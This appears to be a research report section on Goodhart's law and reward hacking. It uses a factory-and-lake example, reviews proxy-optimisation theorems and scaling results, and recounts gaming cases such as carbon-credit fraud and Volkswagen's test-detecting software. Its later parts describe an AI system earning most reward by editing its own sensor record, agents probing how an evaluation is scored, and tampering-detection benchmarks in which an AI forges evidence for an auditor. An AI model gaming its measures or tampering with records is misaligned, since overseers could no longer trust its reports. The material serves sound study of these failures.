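A floor on the reading protects the lake only if the reading still reflects the lake's condition once a system starts trying to influence it. Past records don't show whether it will, because they were collected while people were running the factory in the usual ways. A wide search for high readings finds both plans that make the lake unusually healthy and plans that make the reading unusually wrong, so the outcome depends on which score highest.

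### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can happen at once, but each requires different precautions.

Regressional failure comes from ordinary error. In the simplest model, the measure M is the goal G plus random noise:

M = G + noise

A plan with a very high M probably has both a good G and a lucky error. Suppose the true benefits of 100 plans for the factory have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the index's errors are independent of those benefits and of each other, with the same standard deviation. The top-ranked plan will typically score about 7 points above average but turn out about 3.5 points better than average. Every inexact measure has this gap, but the failure is mild because the chosen plan is still better than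 most of the others. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to deal with, since a designer can use Bayes' rule to discount high readings. Here, discounting corrects the forecast from 7 to 3.5, but it doesn't change which plan ranks first if every plan's error is equally uncertain.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the lake beyond the conditions anyone has observed. The designer's model may be too simple. If the records cover water between 6 and 12 °C, where trout grow faster as the water warms, a straight line fits them well, and a system that uses the line to choose a temperature will keep warming the lake until the fish die. The relationship itself may also change. An oxygen reading between 6 and 10 milligrams per litre may go with a healthy lake, while 15 on a summer afternoon often means an algal bloom, which releases oxygen by day and uses it up at night. *Embedded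 Agency* compares extremal failure to extrapolating beyond the data. This failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be sharp.

Causal failure occurs when acting on the lake breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as with the air pump beside the buoy. The system can also act on a step between the two. A healthy lake produces insects, which attract birds, so a bird count is a fair guide to the lake's health until the factory breeds insects in a shed and releases them. The system can also control a cause that the measure and the goal share. Less phosphorus means clearer water and more trout. Once the system holds phosphorus at its minimum every week, clarity varies mainly with the wind and trout numbers mainly with fishing, so clarity no longer indicates how many trout there are. The lake is better off than before, but making the water even clearer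 may do nothing for the trout.

Adversarial failure involves someone with other aims. The factory's owner, knowing where the buoy is, could put the outfall where the current carries waste away from it. Incentives can cause the same trouble. The cobra effect is named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant model such an incentive by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's old goal. A reward that adds an oxygen term to tonnes of product has the same form. In their model, the agent then finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator never observed or that had never varied. The air pump is such a cause, since the lake had never had one. Maier and colleagues mention image classifiers that learn to recognise insects partly by the foliage behind them. If one of these were used to count insects on the shore, planting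 a hedge in view of the camera might raise the count.

### When the measure leaves something out

Even a measure that is accurate about everything it covers can do harm if it covers too little. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, where people always prefer more of each. Improving an attribute uses scarce resources, so they cannot all increase without limit. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system raises that proxy step by step for as long as it can.

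Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy has fallen to its minimum. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could raise the proxy by reducing that attribute slightly to increase one that the proxy includes, so the process would not have settled.

Hitting the minimum need not be a disaster. The second theorem says when it is. Name any level of true value, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually take the world below it, provided two conditions hold:

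- changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the states that are feasible and worth at least a given amount form a compact set)
- at least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

The guarantee fails without the first condition. That condition holds, for example, when values and costs add up across attributes, further gains in each attribute bring less and less value relative to their cost, and the cost of improving an attribute never gets close to zero.

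For example, a lake might have 12 units of resources to divide among oxygen, trout, clarity and mussels, with each attribute worth the square root of what it gets. An even split of 3 each gives the highest true value, 4 × √3, or 6.93. If the proxy counts every attribute except mussels, it starts at 5.20. The system then moves the mussels' 3 units to the other attributes, which now get 4 each. The proxy rises to 6.00, but the true value falls to 6.00 because the mussels no longer contribute anything.

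Scoring the lake by its worst counted indicator does not save the mussels. That score is 3 at the even split and rises to 4 once the mussels are gone, so the system still makes the move that eliminates them. Requiring each counted attribute to stay at 3 or above does worse if the factory can turn spare resources into product, because the mussels' units are the only ones it may take.

| What the system does | Oxygen, trout, clarity, mussels | True value |
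|---|---|---|
| Maximises the sum of all four square roots | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.93 |
| Maximises the same sum without mussels | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 6.00 |
| Maximises the lowest of the three counted | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 6.00 |
| Maximises the plain total of the three counted | From 4, 4, 4, 0 to 12, 0, 0, 0 | 6.00 to 3.46 |
| Keeps each counted attribute at 3 and turns the rest into product | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 5.20 |

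Scoring by the worst indicator does stop the system from putting all 12 units into oxygen, which a plain total allows.

The loss stays small here because the square root of zero is zero. If each attribute were worth its logarithm instead, the even split would be worth 4.39, and leaving the mussels with 0.01 units would reduce the total to −0.45. The total would fall without limit as their share approached zero, which is the case the second theorem describes.

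### Two remedies in the same model

One remedy is to make the system hold constant every attribute that the proxy leaves out. If the lake starts at 5, 3, 1 and 3 and the mussels must stay at 3, the system evens out the other three. The proxy and the true value both rise by 0.23, because nothing outside the proxy has changed. Impact penalties are meant to achieve this, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

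The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each update, people count the attributes where an extra unit of resources would add the most value in the current state of the world. Near that state, a higher proxy then means a higher true value. This works only if the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers an uncounted attribute only when doing so helps a counted one. If the system might damage uncounted attributes without limit for a trivial gain, a higher proxy no longer guarantees a higher true value, and in the worst case the best policy is to switch the system off at once.

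Combining the remedies works better than using either alone. At each step, people mention only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest fixed. Suppose the lake's attributes start at 6, 3, 2 and 1, which is worth 6.60. The first step evens out the 6 and the 1 to 3.5 each, raising the lake's value to 6.89. The second evens out the 2 and one of the 3.5s, raising it to 6.92. Repeating these steps leads to the best possible state.

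These guarantees require people to see every attribute at every update, know how much each matters, and step in before the system has moved too far. The system must also not interfere with their ability to change its objective.

### When nobody can exploit the proxy

Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy that leaves things out is rarely safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true expected return. In their example, a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally. If the robot can only clean or skip each room, a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because skipping the kitchen never loses more than cleaning another counted room gains. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms.

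Even the better proxy becomes hackable when policies can be randomised. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The first has the higher proxy score (0.5 against 0.4) but the lower true value (0.5 against 1.4). More generally, the main theorem shows that over all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy or nearly free of randomness.

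For any finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. So a controller that picks from 20 fixed operating plans is easier to make safe than one that can set its valves to any position. But the theorem doesn't identify the proxy. To check a candidate, the designer would have to compare its ranking with the true one on all 190 pairs of plans, which requires already knowing how each plan affects the lake.

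The definition may also be too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A plan that scores poorly on the proxy but is very good for the lake makes the proxy hackable, even though an optimiser is unlikely to find that plan and nobody would be worse off if it never did. Calling a proxy hackable also means only that a system could exploit it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a narrower guarantee, which covers only a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired proxy. If the optimised policy scores higher than the reference policy on the proxy, it is no worse under the true reward, which is the assurance a designer wants for most practical purposes.

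### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the same comparison to define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers imagine ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that tracks the goal under it. They therefore call a measure a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. At the factory, the reference policy could be the human operators' behaviour. Mediocre results would then not count as hacking unless they were worse than the operators', and a measure negatively correlated with the lake's health under the operators would not be a proxy.

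The correlation breaks down in situations the reference policy hardly ever reaches, so Laidlaw and colleagues keep the system near those it does reach. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. A policy's occupancy is how often each combination of situation and action comes up under it. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy differs from the reference policy's. If operators bypass the pond in 1% of weeks and the system bypasses it in 2%, χ² is about 0.01. If the system bypasses it in half of all weeks, χ² is about 24.

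If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.8 standard deviations, the true gain is at least 0.75 standard deviations when χ² is 4. When χ² is 9, that lower limit drops to zero, and when it is 16, the lake might be 0.75 standard deviations worse off than under the operators. The same proxy gain therefore guarantees a true gain only if the factory ran much as usual. The theorem doesn't apply if the system does something the operators never did.

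Developers who train language models on human judgements already use a similar restraint. They usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions, but only over actions. Laidlaw and colleagues object that small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of a patient with diabetes, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Similarly, opening a valve a little wider every week could eventually push a lake far outside its healthy range.

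They compared the penalties in five settings and trained every version with five random seeds. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commuting time. The system learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers stuck. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the diabetes proxy prioritised the cost of insulin. In the chatbot setting, the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward was a larger one. In the last setting, a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, the proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants looked watered to it. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

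| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The proxy correlated with the true reward in all five settings, but optimising it alone always did worse than the reference policy. Adding the occupancy penalty always did better than the reference policy, which is good evidence that staying near known behaviour can make a flawed proxy useful. The results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because they use whichever penalty weight gave the highest true reward, and nobody at the lake could know which weight that is. Staying close to the reference policy also limits how much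 a policy can improve. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained on the true reward reached −2.65, far better than any policy kept close to the reference.

For the lake, the designer would have to estimate r by comparing the index with thorough surveys. If 50 surveys gave a correlation of 0.8, the true correlation could easily lie between 0.67 and 0.88. It would also measure only how closely the index tracks what the surveyors looked for.

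### Rare but enormous errors

How well a restraint works depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm from optimisation is weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are much more common than enormous successes, and among the highest scores, a better score goes with a worse result.

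*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty cannot limit how much a system gains from heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance that the index overrates a plan by more than x points is 1/x³, for any x above 1. The chance of overrating by more than 10,000 points is then one in a trillion. A system that makes this happen once in a thousand weeks raises its average score by about 15 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.02. If it instead causes errors of more than a million points once in 100,000 weeks, it gains just as much at a divergence of 0.0003, and in neither case does the lake need to improve. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 would allow the average error to rise by at most 0.2 points.

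The χ² divergence doesn't have this problem. In the same example, it is about a million for the first plan and a hundred million for the second, so a penalty based on it would rule out both. This is a strong reason to prefer it when the errors of an environmental index are unknown.

Picking at random among the plans that reach an acceptable score is no protection either. If the measure's errors have heavy tails, plans that reach a very high score are on average no better for the lake than plans picked without using the score. Raising the required score does keep improving the result if the errors have light enough tails and are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit.

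Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for language. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, then searched for inputs with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A policy that used the best input from the search 1% of the time would have gained only a few hundredths of a point, at a KL divergence above 13. Both models are small and now old, and the researchers warn that later sources of reward may behave differently.

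An environmental index can have a heavy tail for ordinary reasons. Trout caught per hour of fishing is a common measure, and a net lifted after one minute with five trout in it scores 300 an hour. Capping each reading fixes this, because an index that runs from 0 to 100 can't be wrong by more than 100. If the cap applies only to the average, the system can reach it through a few absurd readings without changing the lake.

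### How the curves bend

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (OpenAI, 2022) traced how a true score changes as a proxy for it is optimised. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller models trained to imitate it served as proxies. The gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

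The lake with 12 units behaves the same way if it starts with 2 units each of oxygen, trout and clarity and 6 of mussels. Moving units from mussels to the three counted attributes raises the true value from 6.69 to 6.93, when all four have 3 units. Moving the remaining 3 units of mussels lowers it to 6.00. The proxy rises throughout, from 4.24 to 6.00, so it doesn't show when the true value starts to fall.

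These curves are now history in two respects. The models were too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately, and the paper itself cautioned that the pattern might break down once they could. It also gave no clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, the gain grows roughly as

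√(min{log M, K})

The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The practical advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of M, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks optimising errors.

Under the formula, extra data raises the maximum gain only slowly. In the simplest version of Aouad and colleagues' theory, where every plan that people have compared is available, 100 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and 1,000 allow at most 3.9. A town can collect 100 careful judgements of how different weeks of operation left the lake, but it is unlikely to collect 1,000. The formula also assumes that the judge's preferences reflect everything of value, apart from random mistakes, so it accounts for too little data but not for a judge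 who has never checked the lake for mussels.

Two other recent papers suggest the same thing in less detail. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline with diminishing returns, and that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies language models that act as judges, found higher peak scores with larger judges and with larger models under training. Its fit has six coefficients for only 16 configurations, and the paper does not claim a universal law.

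### Which conditions hold for an ecosystem

The omitted-attribute theorem fits a lake in some ways. Land, water and money for treatment are limited, so attributes compete. Changing a lake far enough in almost any direction ruins it, which is roughly the compactness condition. Some attributes can also fall very low. For example, a species can disappear.

Other assumptions fit badly. One is that more is always better, which the oxygen reading of 15 contradicts, though a designer could count closeness to a healthy range instead. The prediction of unlimited loss is also too strong for a single lake, where the loss can't exceed the death of the lake. It is closer to the truth for the biosphere, because people's lives depend on what is lost.

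The most important difference is that the theorem treats attributes as separate, while the parts of an ecosystem support one another. Suppose the measure counts oxygen, trout and clarity but not insects, and each unit of insects adds some amount to all three. Taking one unit from the insects and dividing it equally gives each counted attribute a third of a unit. If that unit of insects was adding more than a third of a unit to each, all three lose by the move, so the system has a reason to keep the insects. This dependence protects much of a lake even when the measure doesn't list it, but it doesn't protect the freshwater mussel, because nothing measured depends on the mussel.

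The results on error carry over less well. Caps can give the index light tails, but the reassuring theorems also need errors that are independent of the lake's health, and the errors at the factory are not. The current that carries waste past the buoy both makes the index too high and harms the lake, so a system that selects for error also selects for damage.

Staying near a reference policy assumes that the reference remains informative. Maier and colleagues point out that a powerful system changes the data it learns from, an effect known as performativity. The lake also changes on its own. After ten warmer summers, even the old operators' habits would produce conditions that the surveys behind r never covered, so the designer would have to repeat the surveys.

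### More indicators, hidden indicators and milder optimisation

Adding indicators helps more than the theorem suggests. Suppose a lake has 100 attributes with one unit of resources each, and each attribute contributes the square root of its resources to the lake's true value, which starts at 100. If the proxy counts 50 attributes, full optimisation lowers the true value to 71. If it counts 90, the true value falls to 95, and if it counts 99, to 99.5. But any attribute left uncounted still falls to zero, which is a serious loss if that attribute makes the water safe to drink.

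A designer can also keep some indicators out of the objective and use them only as a check, which may do more good than rewarding them if somebody acts on the warning. In the lake with 12 units, suppose people can measure oxygen, trout and clarity but reward only the first two. If nobody intervenes, the system moves to 6 units each of oxygen and trout and none of clarity or mussels, and the true value falls to 4.90, lower than if all three measured indicators had been rewarded. But if people stop the system when clarity has dropped by a fifth, and mussels have declined at the same rate, the lake has 3.6 units each of oxygen and trout and 2.4 each of clarity and mussels, and its true value is still 6.89.

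A hidden indicator works as a check only if it declines along with whatever nobody measures. A system that used up the mussels before it affected clarity would set off no alarm. The indicator also has to stay hidden from the whole design process. If engineers try 20 versions of the controller and keep the one that leaves clarity unharmed, they have optimised for clarity themselves, and clarity becomes a much weaker sign of how the mussels are doing. Having an independent body run the check, and changing the indicators from year to year, would slow this weakening.

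In the same example, milder optimisation does much less damage if the mussels have no threshold. A system that starts from 3 each and goes only halfway, to 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 1.5, lowers the true value to 6.84. That is a tenth of the full loss for half of the shift, because the first units taken from the mussels are the least valuable. But if the population cannot breed below 2 units, going halfway also kills it.

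For the factory, it makes sense to restrain the system before improving the index, because a new indicator corrects only an omission that somebody has noticed. The town can then gradually widen the range of permitted operations, with a full survey of the lake, including the mussels, before each step.

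## Gaming and falsified readings: the record

A survey protects a lake only if nobody can arrange its result in advance. Governments have tied money and permits to environmental measures for decades, and companies' responses are the closest evidence of what would happen if a proxy for substrate health became an AI system's target. The evidence is indirect because companies look for loopholes slowly and their staff can go to prison, and neither limit applies to a capable AI system.

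### Paying factories to destroy their own waste

Some industrial waste gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. HFC-23, a by-product of making the coolant HCFC-22, counted as 11,700 times as potent in the first round of targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. Sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an insulating gas for electrical equipment, counted as 23,900 times as potent. Under a scheme called Joint Implementation, a factory that burned such gas could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect, and the buyer of that credit could emit an extra tonne.

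Burning the waste gas cost so much less than the credits were worth that the waste became valuable. *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015), a review from the Stockholm Environment Institute, puts the price of a credit in mid-2011 at more than €10. Similar factories in developing countries destroyed the gas for less than €1 per credit, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. On those figures, burning a tonne of HFC-23 earned over €117,000 in credits and cost less than €11,700.

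Two industrial sites in Russia ran three of these projects. Two of them began under rules with safeguards against making extra waste. Such a safeguard might credit waste only up to the rate at which the plant produced it in the past. In June 2011 both projects switched to a method without safeguards and recalculated their credits back to January 2010. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that waste jumped to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, not from more product.

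Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that SF6 waste at one plant rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%, an extra 149 tonnes for every 1,000 tonnes of product. If the plant burns all the waste, the air is no cleaner than if it had never made the extra, but the plant earns about 3.6 million more credits. Officials in colonial Hanoi had made a similar mistake when they paid a bounty for each rat tail. According to the 2023 University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?*, people soon saw tailless rats in the city, and some set up rat farms.

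Burning extra waste is gaming, since the plants did destroy the gas, but some of the figures look more like false readings. In some periods the projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had produced. In their first documents, they reported that the sites had burned part of their HFC-23 before the scheme began, which lowered the credits they could claim. In the revised documents of 2011, they reported that the sites had burned none before then. A different auditing firm confirmed each version.

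Schneider and Kollmuss detected the problem by comparing the projects' own monitoring data with historical levels. The projects also claimed to prevent more SF6 emissions than Russia's national inventory listed for the years before they started (93 to 199 tonnes a year, compared with 28 to 53). Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66 to 79% of the credits they earned while no safeguards applied.

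A similar comparison exposed a cruder exaggeration in Ukraine, where companies claimed credits for removing coal from waste heaps that might otherwise have caught fire. A survey had found that 78% of the heaps in one region were burning or had burned at some time. The companies treated this as proof that 78% of the coal would have burned between 2008 and 2012. *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* also added up the coal that all these projects claimed to have extracted. The total, which nobody could have seen from a single project's report, was about 30% of Ukraine's coal production.

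Oversight failed partly because the countries that hosted the projects approved them. Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that 97% of all Joint Implementation credits were issued without international oversight. Russia also had little reason to refuse projects, because its industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed and it could easily meet its own target even after giving credits away.

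A parallel scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), let factories in developing countries earn credits for destroying HFC-23. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) showed that the factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. The European Union later banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market, and the scheme's administrators revised their rules.

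The total damage under that scheme is less certain. Munnings, Leard and Bento studied both the perverse incentives and the cautious parts of the rules. Carbon Pulse reports their finding that excess credits for some projects and missing credits for others may have cancelled out. This matters for the atmosphere because the effect there depends on total emissions. If the harm were local, such as pollution of a town's lake by a factory with excess credits, extra protection for a lake elsewhere would not help the trout in the polluted one.

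### A gas measure that held up

*Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* gave a high overall rating to only one of the large project types it examined, the removal of nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants. These projects also earned credits for destroying a waste gas, so paying for destruction can't fully explain why the Russian scheme failed.

One likely reason for the difference is the size of the reward. Nitrous oxide counted as 310 times as potent as carbon dioxide, so an extra tonne of it earned less than a thirtieth as much as an extra tonne of HFC-23. Producing nitrous oxide on purpose also wastes ammonia that the plant could have turned into acid.

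Governments also had figures that did not come from the plants. Of the 41 registered projects, 39 were in the European Union, where industrial plants needed permits based on the best available techniques. Official guidance from 2007 put the emissions of a well-run existing plant at no more than 1.85 kilograms of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid, although the industry argued for 2.5. An official could therefore notice if a plant's claimed starting emissions were far too high.

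The host country's own emissions target may also have mattered. A country gave up one of its emission permits for every credit it issued, so if it had no permits to spare, crediting an imaginary reduction forced it to cut emissions elsewhere. Germany had none to spare, and Yeo reports that 97% of its credits earned a high rating, whereas more than 80% of those from Russia and Ukraine raised serious concerns. The available evidence does not distinguish between these explanations, but all of them suggest that a factory's designer should keep the reward for each extra unit small, take the baseline from somebody else, and assign the checking to a party that loses something when the figure is wrong.

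### Volkswagen's emissions software

Before a carmaker can sell a new model, the car has to pass an exhaust test. For many years this took place only in a laboratory, where the car stood still while its driven wheels turned on rollers. Regulators measured nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a car that exceeded the limit failed. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars that were cheap to run and met strict American limits, but its engineers found it hard to do both.

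They wrote software that tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the pattern of the laboratory test, the car used its emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and its nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the American limit.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, found the problem through a study it hoped would show Europeans that American diesels were clean. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to attach portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both far exceeded the emissions limit. After the results came out in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for repair, but California's regulator retested them and they still failed.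 The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Since 2017 the European Union has required new models to pass a road test as well.

The company deceived regulators, but the laboratory readings were correct, so in this report's terms the software was gaming the test. A more accurate instrument in the laboratory would have given the same result. The fraud came to light when engineers measured the same quantity in conditions that the software did not detect as a test. If inspectors always came to a factory on the first Monday of the month, its controller could do the same by sending the waste through the treatment pond only for a few days beforehand.

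### A prediction about the Red List

The International Union for Conservation of Nature publishes the Red List, which sorts species by their risk of extinction. Its Red List Index turns the categories into a single number:

RLI = 1 − (sum of the species' weights) / (5 × number of species)

A species of least concern has a weight of 0 and an extinct one a weight of 5, with the other categories in between. The index ranges from 0, when all species are extinct, to 1, when all are of least concern. In a list of ten species, moving one to the next safer category raises the index by 0.02.

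Newton (2011), in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*, predicted that using this index to judge progress towards a policy target could change which species conservationists try to help and how experts carry out the assessments.

Paying a conservation agency according to the index might change which species it chooses to help. Under one of the Red List's criteria, a species with fewer than 250 mature individuals is endangered, and one with at least 250 can be classed as vulnerable, a less severe category. If that criterion decides the category, a lasting rise from 240 to 260 improves the index, but a fall from 240 to 60 leaves it unchanged, because a species becomes critically endangered only below 50. The agency would therefore help the species nearest a boundary and could neglect one in rapid decline. This would be gaming rather than falsification, because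 the chosen species really would increase.

Pressure on the assessors could lead to tampering. They have to decide whether a species changed category because its condition changed or because people learned more about it, and the index should count only changes in condition. Somebody who wants the index to show a better result has a reason to influence that judgement. Newton recommended systems to prevent people from manipulating the indicators and the assessments behind them. His argument is a prediction from Goodhart's law, so it is weaker evidence than the Russian factories' monitoring data.

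### England's habitat score

England ties permission to build to a measure of nature. Since 2024 most developers have had to show a biodiversity net gain of at least 10%, which they calculate in units:

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness reflects how rare and valuable a habitat type is and runs from 2 to 8 for the habitats in the scheme's main table. Condition runs from 1 for poor to 3 for good. Strategic significance adds as much as 15% if the site serves a local plan for nature recovery.

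If a developer builds over 6 hectares of common grassland in poor condition, with a distinctiveness of 2, the land is worth 12 units and the developer owes 13.2. A little over a hectare of grassland in good condition, with a distinctiveness of 4, would supply those units. The full calculation requires more land than this because it discounts new habitat for delay and the risk of failure, but the formula still lets quality replace area. The better grassland has only been promised when building starts on the original field.

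Early results follow this pattern. CIEEM's *New Study Assesses the Impacts of Biodiversity Net Gain in England* describes a study of local authorities that adopted the requirement before it became law. Across the study area, the approved developments reduced non-urban habitat by 34%, and developers generally compensated by committing to create smaller areas of better habitat. The effect on wildlife depends on whether developers keep those commitments and whether a higher score means more wildlife.

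In *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity*, Marshall, Wade and colleagues (2024) compared the metric's scores with long-running species records from 24 sites. With area fixed at one hectare, habitats with higher scores did better on most measures of plant diversity, although each extra unit was associated with only about 1% more plant species. They found no relationship between the score and any of the measures for birds or butterflies. However, only 8 sites had bird data and 13 had butterfly data, and the researchers could match scores to plants more precisely than to animals, so they could have missed a weak relationship.

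A study of insects and other small animals on the ground found a similar result. In *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*, Duffus, Atkins and colleagues (2025) set traps in 36 fields and other parcels of land in and around Oxfordshire, counted the animals they caught, and identified many of the species from DNA. They found no reliable link between a parcel's score and either the number of animals or the number of species. Nationally scarce species turned up about as often in low-scoring habitats as in high-scoring ones.

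Both studies compared existing sites, so they show how well the score worked before developers had time to respond to it. They do not show that the requirement made it worse. The score had almost no connection to insects to begin with, so developers' responses could not have weakened that connection much. Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate positively with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, and by that definition the score would hardly count as a proxy for insects.

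The Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England* (2025) warns that the scheme risks replacing lost habitats with smaller, less diverse ones in worse condition, and recommends checking whether this happens in practice. The government has narrowed the requirement. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *BNG Update* (2026) explains that sites under 0.2 hectares have been exempt since 6 August 2026 unless the work harms priority habitat there. The committee that reviews the government's impact assessments called the case for this change unfit for purpose. Mondaq's *BNG In England* (2026) describes planned changes to the score itself, which concern where developers may create habitat and how they classify former industrial land. Both research teams want species to play a larger part in the score, but it would still depend on habitat.

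### When a system can alter its own readings

The companies in these cases had to persuade an official or pass a test. An AI system that runs a factory's computers may be able to change the record of the lake directly. In the simplest arrangement, its action affects the lake, the lake affects the sensor, and so on until the reward:

action → lake → sensor → record → reward

The designer wants the system to earn its reward by this route, but the system may also be able to act directly on the sensor or the record. The reward depends only on the record, so the same number earns the same reward whichever route produced it.

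Suppose the factory's reward is its weekly output in tonnes plus 10 points for each milligram of oxygen per litre in the record. The lake needs about 8 milligrams per litre to stay healthy, and untreated waste lowers the level to 4.

| Action | Output | Oxygen in the lake | Oxygen in the record | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the waste | 970 | 8 | 8 | 1,050 |
| Bypass the pond | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 1,040 |
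| Bypass the pond and run an air pump at the buoy | 998 | 4 | 8 | 1,078 |
| Bypass the pond and edit the record | 1,000 | 4 | 8 | 1,080 |

The reward works as intended as long as the system can only choose whether to treat the waste. If it also has access to the database, it earns the most by editing the record. Doubling the weight on oxygen doesn't help, because the weight applies to the recorded oxygen level. Treatment then earns 1,130 points, and editing still earns more, at 1,160.

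A system will not necessarily find this option. It needs access to the record, and it has to stumble on tampering during training or understand its situation well enough to plan it. Current systems do pay attention to how people score them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in a July incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation was scored.

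### Tests of tampering detectors

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies measurement tampering, in which a system alters several measurements at once, making them all indicate a good outcome that did not happen. The researchers hope to detect this from the model's internals, since a model that predicts the false readings may also represent the tampering that causes them.

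They assume that people understand some examples well enough to rule out tampering. At the lake, these trusted examples could be weeks when human operators ran the factory. The rest are untrusted, such as the weeks when the AI system was in charge. In some untrusted weeks every reading is good because the lake is healthy, and in others because something altered the readings. The detector has to distinguish the two without correct labels for any untrusted week.

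Roger and colleagues built four sets of text-based examples. In one, a short computer program starts with a diamond in a vault, and three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In a tampered example, a robber removes the diamond, but a hard rock remains and altered functions return the expected shine and description. Another set consists of stories about an AI with a profit target. In some of them, the AI plans to fool the auditor with a forged bank website. The task in the third set is to judge whether a text meets a given condition, and in the fourth, whether code that passes its tests is correct.

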